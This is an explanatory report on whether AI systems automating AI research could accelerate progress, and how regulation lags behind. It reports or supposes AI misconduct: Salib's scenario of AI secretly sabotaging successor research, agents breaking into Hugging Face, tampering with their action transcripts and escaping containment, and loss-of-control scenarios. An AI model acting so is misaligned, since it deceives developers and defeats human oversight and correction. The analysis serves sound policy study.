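AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If a training run takes 100 hours, split equally between two processes, and AI systems make one process ten times as fast, the run still takes 55 hours. Further work on that process can save at most another five. Cunningham and colleagues expect this imbalance to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI systems can improve the part that limits it. They also think that abilities whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, may accelerate well before those that need judgement.

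Computing power will not stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for training still better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is obviously already operating within AI companies. The loop makes acceleration more likely than Eth and Davidson's model suggests, but also slower to arrive, because it depends on factories, power stations and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

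### How much AI research AI does

There is plenty of evidence that AI tools help, but much of it comes from asking people whether they feel more productive. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Anthropic staff said an early version of Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. A controlled trial that METR ran with experienced programmers in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust such answers. AI tools made the programmers slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become any better at judging their own speed.

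Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measure is more objective, but it does not measure progress, since programmers sometimes improve a program by deleting code.

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude makes decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These scores don't measure how much AI speeds up research. Even if AI did a quarter of researchers' work without supervision, the same staff could do only about 1.33 times as much, because the other three-quarters would take them as long as before.

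Outside researchers have studied other parts of the work. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But a highly rated idea may still fail when tried. Cunningham and colleagues report that Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who examined four attempts at autonomous research in 2026, found weaknesses both in taste (judging what is worth trying) and in carrying out the work.

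Four attempts are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. But the result fits METR's finding in November that none of the AI tests its models designed were useful. It also fits the companies' own benchmark results, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a piece of software run better, but often fail at complex debugging. The evidence that AI can do research is strongest for tasks where someone has already defined success.

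### Is the loop sustaining itself?

In the system card, or technical report, that it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which is close to double. Neither finding can show whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining, because some of the added speed may have come from using more chips.

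*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of AI progress is a poor guide to whether that progress is self-reinforcing. It describes the feedback loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. If each patient infects 1.1 others, an epidemic is growing, though there may be too few patients for anyone to notice for weeks. Similarly, AI research could become self-reinforcing before progress visibly speeds up. Progress could also be fast without feedback, just as thousands of people can fall ill from one contaminated well without infecting each other.

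Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to measure the feedback itself. They score models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, after which further progress is about 15% harder. Without more researchers or computers, progress will therefore slow unless a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

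Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much better models have raised research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Since this is less than 15%, they conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

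This is the best available calculation, but its conclusion could easily be wrong. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grew tenfold each year instead, and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. But 9% is probably too high, because Anthropic's staff may have exaggerated and their labour is only one input to research. However, the 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent rate could be higher. If research productivity had doubled over the last five points, it would be growing by about 15% a point, enough to meet even the higher threshold that assumes tripling.

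According to METR's note on the paper, Cunningham and colleagues cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask AI companies to publish more data, particularly on how much each company spends on running AI researchers compared with human staff and experiments. OpenAI has revealed only that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. That increase could have taken the share from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

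Forecasters disagree, partly because they are predicting different things. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power (which counts better software as well as more chips) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among people with excellent forecasting records was 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts could both be right, because Clark's is about automation and the study's is about how fast computing power grows. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down.

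### Would AI systems refuse to improve themselves?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the loop may never start, because the AI systems would not want it to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, begins with the usual reason for people to fear a much more capable AI, which is that it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and be impossible to stop. An AI system about to build a more capable successor would have the same reason to fear it. (Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" only to describe how such a system would behave.)

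Salib argues that a system may struggle to give its successor its own goals, because its real goals may not be the ones its programmers wrote down. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A system like this could copy its written instructions into a successor, but the successor might learn to value something else from them. To pass on its real goals, the system would first have to find them among the billions of numbers that make up its model, which human researchers cannot yet do reliably.

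Salib thinks understanding the danger of self-improvement is probably the easiest ability for AI systems to acquire, since most people can follow the argument. Improving on the best existing AI is harder, and making sure that a more capable system shares one's goals is harder still. If AI systems acquire these abilities in that order, any system able to improve itself will already understand why it should not. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He thinks the first few self-improving systems could agree to hold back, and might even sabotage human research by adding bugs or spoiling data.

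This objection works well against Good's version of the story, in which the machine decides what to build, but it is much weaker against research that people direct. Salib himself makes an exception for tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, and he accepts that people could push AI beyond human ability on their own. An agent told to make a training program run faster does not have to decide whether its successor should exist, because people have already decided that. They can also divide the work into thousands of tasks that each look harmless.

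The evidence since 2024 also suggests that understanding the danger is not enough to make a system refuse to help build its successors. Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the argument for AI risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another. Much more capable models now help with research on their own successors. Salib could reply that these models don't yet have lasting goals of their own to protect, and he may well be right. But if systems can do expert research without such goals, AI companies can automate a great deal of research before his argument applies to those systems.

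If a model openly refused, its developer would probably retrain it or use a different one. Secret sabotage would be harder to deal with, and could produce the levelling-off that Salib predicts. He presents this as a way AI systems might save people from building something worse. But the developer would be running models that deceived it and damaged its work, and it might mistake the levelling-off for an ordinary slowdown in research.

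## Why self-improvement could make delay more dangerous

Premise 4 is that automated research makes waiting for harm much riskier than it already is. The opposite could happen if AI systems secretly sabotaged research on their successors, as Salib imagines, because progress would level off and governments would have more time to write rules. People usually argue for the premise by pointing to speed, but outsiders could also have less to see, developers could understand less of their own research, and a mistake could become impossible to correct. Each of these four reasons could hold without the others. For example, research could stay slow and still go badly wrong where no outsider could see it.

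### Less time

Suppose some measure of AI ability, such as the time horizon, doubles in the next four months. Twelve doublings would multiply it by 4,096. At a constant rate, they would take 48 months. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, all twelve take 4 × (1 − 0.9^12) ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 28.7 months. If each takes 1.1 times as long, perhaps because the easy discoveries run out, all twelve take 85.5 months. The table shows how much the measure would grow while a government worked on a rule.

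| Time spent on the rule | Each doubling takes 0.9 times as long | Constant rate | Each doubling takes 1.1 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 times | 8 times | 7 times |
| Two years | 415 times | 64 times | 31 times |
| Three years | 3.8 million times | 512 times | 106 times |

A government would struggle to tell in time which column described its situation. After a year the three cases differ by less than a factor of two, while METR's confidence interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, spanned more than a factor of ten. The difference might not become obvious until well into the second year, when the first case is already pulling far ahead.

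The 3.8 million figure comes from a formula that must eventually fail, so it is not a forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 0.9 times as long as the last, all of them fit within 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however many there are. Nothing can double endlessly in 40 months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses what might stop the acceleration. By the twelfth doubling, AI would have to become twice as capable in about five and a half weeks, but training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers would have to get most of their gains by improving models they had already trained, and it is unclear how much improvement that allows.

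Developers may also run short of data. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting a model attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can verify. This is harder in biology, where a model may have to wait for an experiment with real cells. Some problems also have to be solved one after another, so a million extra researchers would not help much.

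For a regulator, the timing of these limits matters most. If the acceleration stops after three doublings, it will have saved about five weeks compared with the constant rate, too little for a legislature to notice, but if it stops after twelve, it will have saved more than 19 months.

Chan and colleagues also calculate a steeper case, in which AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back. The first doubling takes four and a half months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks. But the formula also implies endless doublings within about 19 months, which is impossible, so it must fail within two months of the tenfold speed-up. The 76% is also very uncertain. It is based on three fields of AI research, and for two of them the plausible range includes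 values at which progress would slow down. The calculation shows that a large acceleration is compatible with the data, but it does not reliably estimate the size of that acceleration.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that calculations like these measure the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but this use took up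 no more than 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because the developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades and reject scenarios in which it takes off suddenly. They want governments to rely mainly on resilience, as Wildavsky did, and warn that drastic controls would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

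Narayanan and Kapoor's objection probably holds for many harms. A model that becomes ten times as capable in a year cannot put a country's accountants out of work until their employers have bought it and reorganized the office around it. The objection is much weaker for harms that come before adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks arise mainly in deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI and had no customers.

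AI companies also adopt their own products unusually fast because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and their staff know the company's methods best. By Anthropic's own measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Slow adoption can favour attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

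### Less to see

Regulation after harm depends on somebody noticing the harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of halting AI development, argue that with self-improving AI there may be nothing to notice until it is too late. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they see a decent chance that AI development will get out of control once AI systems can automate all AI research, and they add that this could in theory happen quietly in a laboratory. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be for this to happen. They write that a chimpanzee's brain is much like a human one but about a quarter of the size, and that it would be hard to tell from the brains alone that only humans would reach the moon.

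The comparison supports the claim that thresholds are hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that crossing one has sudden effects. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before any of them reached the moon. Automated researchers would work far faster, but they would still need chips, electricity and time for experiments.

The point about secrecy is stronger, because companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a great deal of automation could happen without outsiders knowing. According to Chan and colleagues, existing AI reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies should measure. Unlike a car, which had to be on the road before it could kill many people, a model that helps design its successor can have its most important effect before the public has seen either model.

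The events of 2026 suggest that there may be some warning before a disaster. Outsiders learned within months that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and several other organisations. The attack on Hugging Face was one of two things that persuaded Dario Amodei that AI companies should slow down. These incidents do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who said only that disaster could come without warning. But a government might reasonably hope for more such warnings and plan to act on them.

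That plan works only if warnings come early enough. A warning shot can happen only while AI systems can do noticeable harm but not yet irreparable harm. Suppose that four doublings separate these two levels, starting after the eighth. If every doubling takes four months, this period lasts 16 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the period lasts about six months. Congress took nearly a year and a half to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which was fast. Even if the warning came on the first day of the period, a law passed at that speed would be slightly late in the first case and almost a year late in the second.

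People also have to notice the warning. Hugging Face raised the alarm about the July attack before OpenAI did, and the agents had tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. More capable agents might be better at such tampering. If people then noticed fewer incidents, it would be hard to tell whether the agents had become safer or better at hiding what they did.

Finally, a warning about one danger may be little help with another. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate and leave the environment their developer meant to keep them in, a small-scale loss of control. It is much weaker evidence about other dangers. If a model subtly spoiled the training of its successor, no outside company would be there to report it. If one developer pulled far ahead of its rivals, all its models might still be following instructions perfectly. Legislators can also fix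 the wrong problem, as Congress did after thalidomide when it required proof that new drugs work.

Even a clear warning may not persuade the people who can act on it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay about the reaction to Amodei's proposal, Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". But the warnings had some effect, since the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

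### Less human understanding

A researcher who asks AI agents for a hundred experiments overnight may know little more than the scores, whereas one who writes an experiment by hand usually knows why each part is there. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. By oversight they mean that people understand the research and use that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-written code. A company capable of good oversight may still not provide it, because checking takes time and money.

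Oversight can fall further behind even while it improves. Suppose a company's staff make 100 changes a week to its training software, and reviewers properly check 90 of them. AI agents then start making 2,000 changes a week, and better tools let the same reviewers check 1,500. The reviewers now check nearly 17 times as many changes, but 500 a week go unchecked instead of 10. Each unchecked change may also matter more, because a faster research process builds on it sooner.

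Full automation could make these numbers far more lopsided. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. If the estimate is roughly right, each human researcher at a company with 5,000 of them would have about 4,000 automated researchers to supervise.

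*Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists several other ways the gap could widen. AI systems might produce results that people find hard to follow, such as new kinds of mathematics. Researchers who no longer write code might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes in it. A company might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave decisions about dangerous systems to a few people.

Automation could also narrow the gap. If agents do the routine work, researchers have more time for checking. Agents leave detailed logs of what they did and often of their reasoning, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. AI tools may also find errors more cheaply than people do, and AI systems may eventually make fewer errors. Similarly, modern programming languages hide most of what happens inside the computer, but people can use them to write much more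 complicated software that still does roughly what they intended.

Regulators could use the same tools to read every incident report a company files, or to search logs that would take an inspector years to read. But much of the regulatory lag comes from people waiting for other people. If AI made OSHA's preparation of proposals ten times as fast and changed nothing else, its average significant standard would take about 44 months, down from 93, because employers would still need time to comment and officials would need time to answer them. In the accelerating case above, the formula stops giving values at 40 months, before the standard would be finished.

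Nobody yet knows whether automation is widening or narrowing the gap. Safety may be harder to speed up than ability because it is harder to measure. A benchmark shows fairly quickly whether a model can solve more problems, but a model that conceals its misbehaviour can look safer than it is. Chan and colleagues say that recent models have been harder to oversee and that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI systems as overseers. Companies do have a commercial reason to catch mistakes, since bad research wastes computing power, but that reason is weakest for mistakes that raise a model's scores.

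*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that would help settle the question. For example, a company could recheck a sample of old changes and count the errors its reviewers missed, or record how often AI systems take part in important decisions. Until companies collect such measurements, the argument from lost understanding is plausible but largely untested.

### Less chance to correct

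With cars, each stage of the lag eventually ended. Self-improvement would be most dangerous if it led to a harm that made some of the stages impossible to complete. People have suggested two ways this could happen.

One danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or change AI systems that act against their interests. Chan and colleagues describe agents that spread beyond their developer's computers and form networks that are hard to contain. Even if governments detected the harm, established its cause and passed a law, the developer could not comply, because switching off its own servers would leave copies running elsewhere. The old model would also never leave use, so there would be no turnover.

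The other danger is a decisive lead, which would break the sequence earlier, at the decision. Courts, legislatures and rival states cannot restrain a company or government that can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them. A developer with far better AI than anyone else might influence its regulators or simply ignore them. A government with such a lead might do the same to its own courts or to other countries. Those countries could attack first if they saw this coming. The two dangers partly exclude each other, because a developer that has lost control of its systems gains little power from them.

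Acceleration makes a decisive lead more likely because the same head start produces a larger gap in ability. Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about that much. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the rival. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the leader is about seven times as capable when it completes its twelfth doubling, with the rival still four months behind.

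But rivals copy one another. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI do not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If he is right, no developer will stay ahead long enough to escape regulation. However, that gap closed while leading companies were selling their best models to the public, which gave rivals plenty to study. A company that kept its best models for its own research would give rivals less to study. Abiri also does not think the rapid spread of AI is a reason to delay regulation. He argues that a country that drops its safeguards to get ahead will soon lose the lead and still face the danger.

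Loss of control also depends on several assumptions. The systems must be able to survive outside their developer's control, and their behaviour must conflict seriously with what people want. Defenders, who will have capable AI of their own, must fail to stop them, and the failure must be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step needs its own evidence. An agent that escapes from a test shows that containment can fail, but not that people would be unable to recover. The paper also describes a slower route, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Delegation alone would not amount to loss of control, since people who can still replace the systems or change the arrangement keep their influence.

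Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumptions more broadly. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge of advanced AI, and controlling it to become a larger part of many jobs. Optimists can add that very capable AI, if it acts in people's interests, could repair mistakes made before it arrived. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that people could leave some problems to such systems. But they argue that other problems would arise before the systems were ready, and that some opportunities to act would already have passed, for example if one country had seized most of the resources in space.

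This argument has the least direct evidence of the four, because nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system. Waiting for that evidence also makes the least sense here, because getting it would require the disaster to happen.

### Warnings from inside the industry

Many of the people who make these arguments now work for the companies that build frontier models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

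His claim about speed goes somewhat beyond Anthropic's system card and METR's estimate, which suggest at most a near-doubling of the pace. The botnet would be an enormous disaster but not necessarily an irreversible one, because people could in principle clean or replace the hijacked computers.

Amodei asked for AI development to slow down, not halt. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of capable ones. Now that models are capable enough, he believes that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published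 in November, Amodei (2026) repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Others are more alarmed. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

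GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published the paper by Chan, Winter and their 20 co-authors on 28 September. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one but are probably getting close. They also accept that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

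According to Alberto, some sceptics dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing before Anthropic's stock market flotation. A company does gain by suggesting that its product is extraordinarily powerful, and it may gain more if the resulting rules burden smaller rivals. But commercial interest doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio, who have no frontier models to sell, signed a similar warning. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics objected that it ignored the harm AI was already doing in favour of hypothetical threats. That criticism is harder to apply to the break-ins of 2026, which happened to real organisations, but it still applies to warnings about extinction.

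Amodei writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The complaint is fair when applied to the general claim, because nobody has yet shown how to control a system much more capable than its overseers.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether recursive improvement is possible at all. Even so, 20 of them identified the automation of AI research as one of the most urgent risks. A government does not have to wait until researchers agree. In the earlier two-period example, a one-in-ten chance of danger was enough to justify holding a technology back, provided the harm was large and somebody used the delay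 to run a good test.

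## AI rules meant to act before harm

Several governments already have laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, although no AI model is known to have caused one. Acting before harm removes only part of the regulatory lag. A legislature can skip detection and attribution, the stages of finding victims and establishing what hurt them, but it still has to agree on a rule. Companies then have to comply, and older systems have to be retired. These remaining stages may even take longer without the public pressure that a scandal creates.

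### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the harms it addressed were already familiar. The Dutch tax authority, for example, had used a risk-scoring program while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair three months before the proposal. But most of the harm people now fear from frontier models had not occurred by then.

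The European Commission's proposal did not cover general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by purpose, so it banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants, and left most others alone. A program that ranks CVs fits this scheme, but a model that can rank CVs, write software and plan a holiday has no single purpose. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI. Negotiators added rules for it after ChatGPT appeared, and were still arguing about frontier models in the last weeks of talks in December 2023.

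The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The table combines the Act's main dates, including those in timelines from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

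| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
| December 2026 | New bans on AI-made sexual abuse images apply | 67 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
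| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The EU's high-risk rules will take only slightly less time than the 93 months OSHA took on average to issue a significant standard. Existing systems get extra time to comply. General-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027, and some high-risk systems that public authorities use have until August 2030.

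The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026 through an amending law that took effect six days before many of them were due. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that would check compliance. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the postponement did not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

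The same law banned AI systems that make realistic nude images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and those that foreseeably produce them because their makers did not take adequate precautions. Legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps as their reason, so here the EU acted after harm had appeared, as regulators usually do. But having an existing law to amend made the response faster. The amendments took effect eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

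The Act therefore only partly avoided the lag. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect 11 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the Commission could not fine developers until about three weeks after the attack. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model still in testing. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a company might use a model for its own research for months before doing that.

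### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws specifically about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of its definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or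 escaping control.

All the duties in the table begin on 1 January of the year shown.

| Duty | Trigger | California | New York | Illinois | Stage it could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | A large developer trains a frontier model | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Decision |
| Publish a report on a new model | Release outside the company | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Detection |
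| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Detection |
| Report a critical safety incident | The developer discovers it (California) or reasonably believes it happened | 2026, within 15 days | 2027, within 72 hours | 2027, within 72 hours | Detection and attribution |
| File a statement of owners and contacts | A large developer operates in the state | None | 2027 | 2027 | Attribution |
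| Hire an independent auditor | Once a year | None | None | 2028 | Compliance |
| Officials recommend changes to the law | Once a year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Decision |

These duties have little effect on turnover, because a developer can already switch off a hosted model quickly and no state can recall published weights.

Requiring a company to publish a framework could shorten the decision stage because the company has to say in advance what it will do about a dangerous ability. The state can then fine the company for breaking its own rules without first writing a rule about that danger. But the fines are small relative to a large company's revenue. California can charge at most $1 million per violation, and the other two states can charge up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less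 than an hour. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $300 million.

The laws are weak partly because stronger versions failed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required testing before release and a way to shut models down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing models they themselves had found unreasonably dangerous, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban, and the original bill's fines were ten times the present ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*.

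Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law more favourably, as a way for California to collect the evidence it would need for later rules. This approach is sensible if those rules arrive in time. Requiring companies to produce the evidence also eases the evidence dilemma.

When the Illinois bill was signed, its sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that governments had responded to every transformative technology, from cars to air travel, by building safeguards, the Daily Herald reported. Governments did build them for cars, but the important ones took most of a century. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so a developer would find it expensive to avoid them.

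### Congress and the September accord

The federal government has no comparable law. President Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023, and President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. His administration has also tried to discourage state AI laws by threatening to sue states and withhold their broadband funding.

Congress had draft AI bills when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, much as it had a drug bill ready in 1937. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the main ones. The Frontier Act, introduced that month by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let a new Commerce Department official license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act,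 also from July, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. In September, two House members cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the government's standards institute for guidelines on tracking AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

None of these bills had become law by early December. In September, the House had only a week left before its break for the midterm elections. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush. He told the companies to slow themselves down if they wanted to, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, on lawmakers' habit of waiting for a crisis: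 "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

At the end of September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. An agreement among rivals improves somewhat on one company acting alone, because each gives something up. But any company can stop complying when a rival gets ahead, and the government cannot punish it.

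Congress was not yet slow by its own standards when AP published its report on 4 December, less than five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The drug law of 1938 took eight and a half months from the first reports of poisoning, and the law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill took nearly a year and a half. But even a quick law will apply to noticeably better models than those that prompted it.

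Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. AP lists their leading ideas as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, but found no consensus on which should become law. Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law requiring reports and outside evaluation probably has the best chance, because it already has sponsors in both parties and the largest developers have supported something similar.

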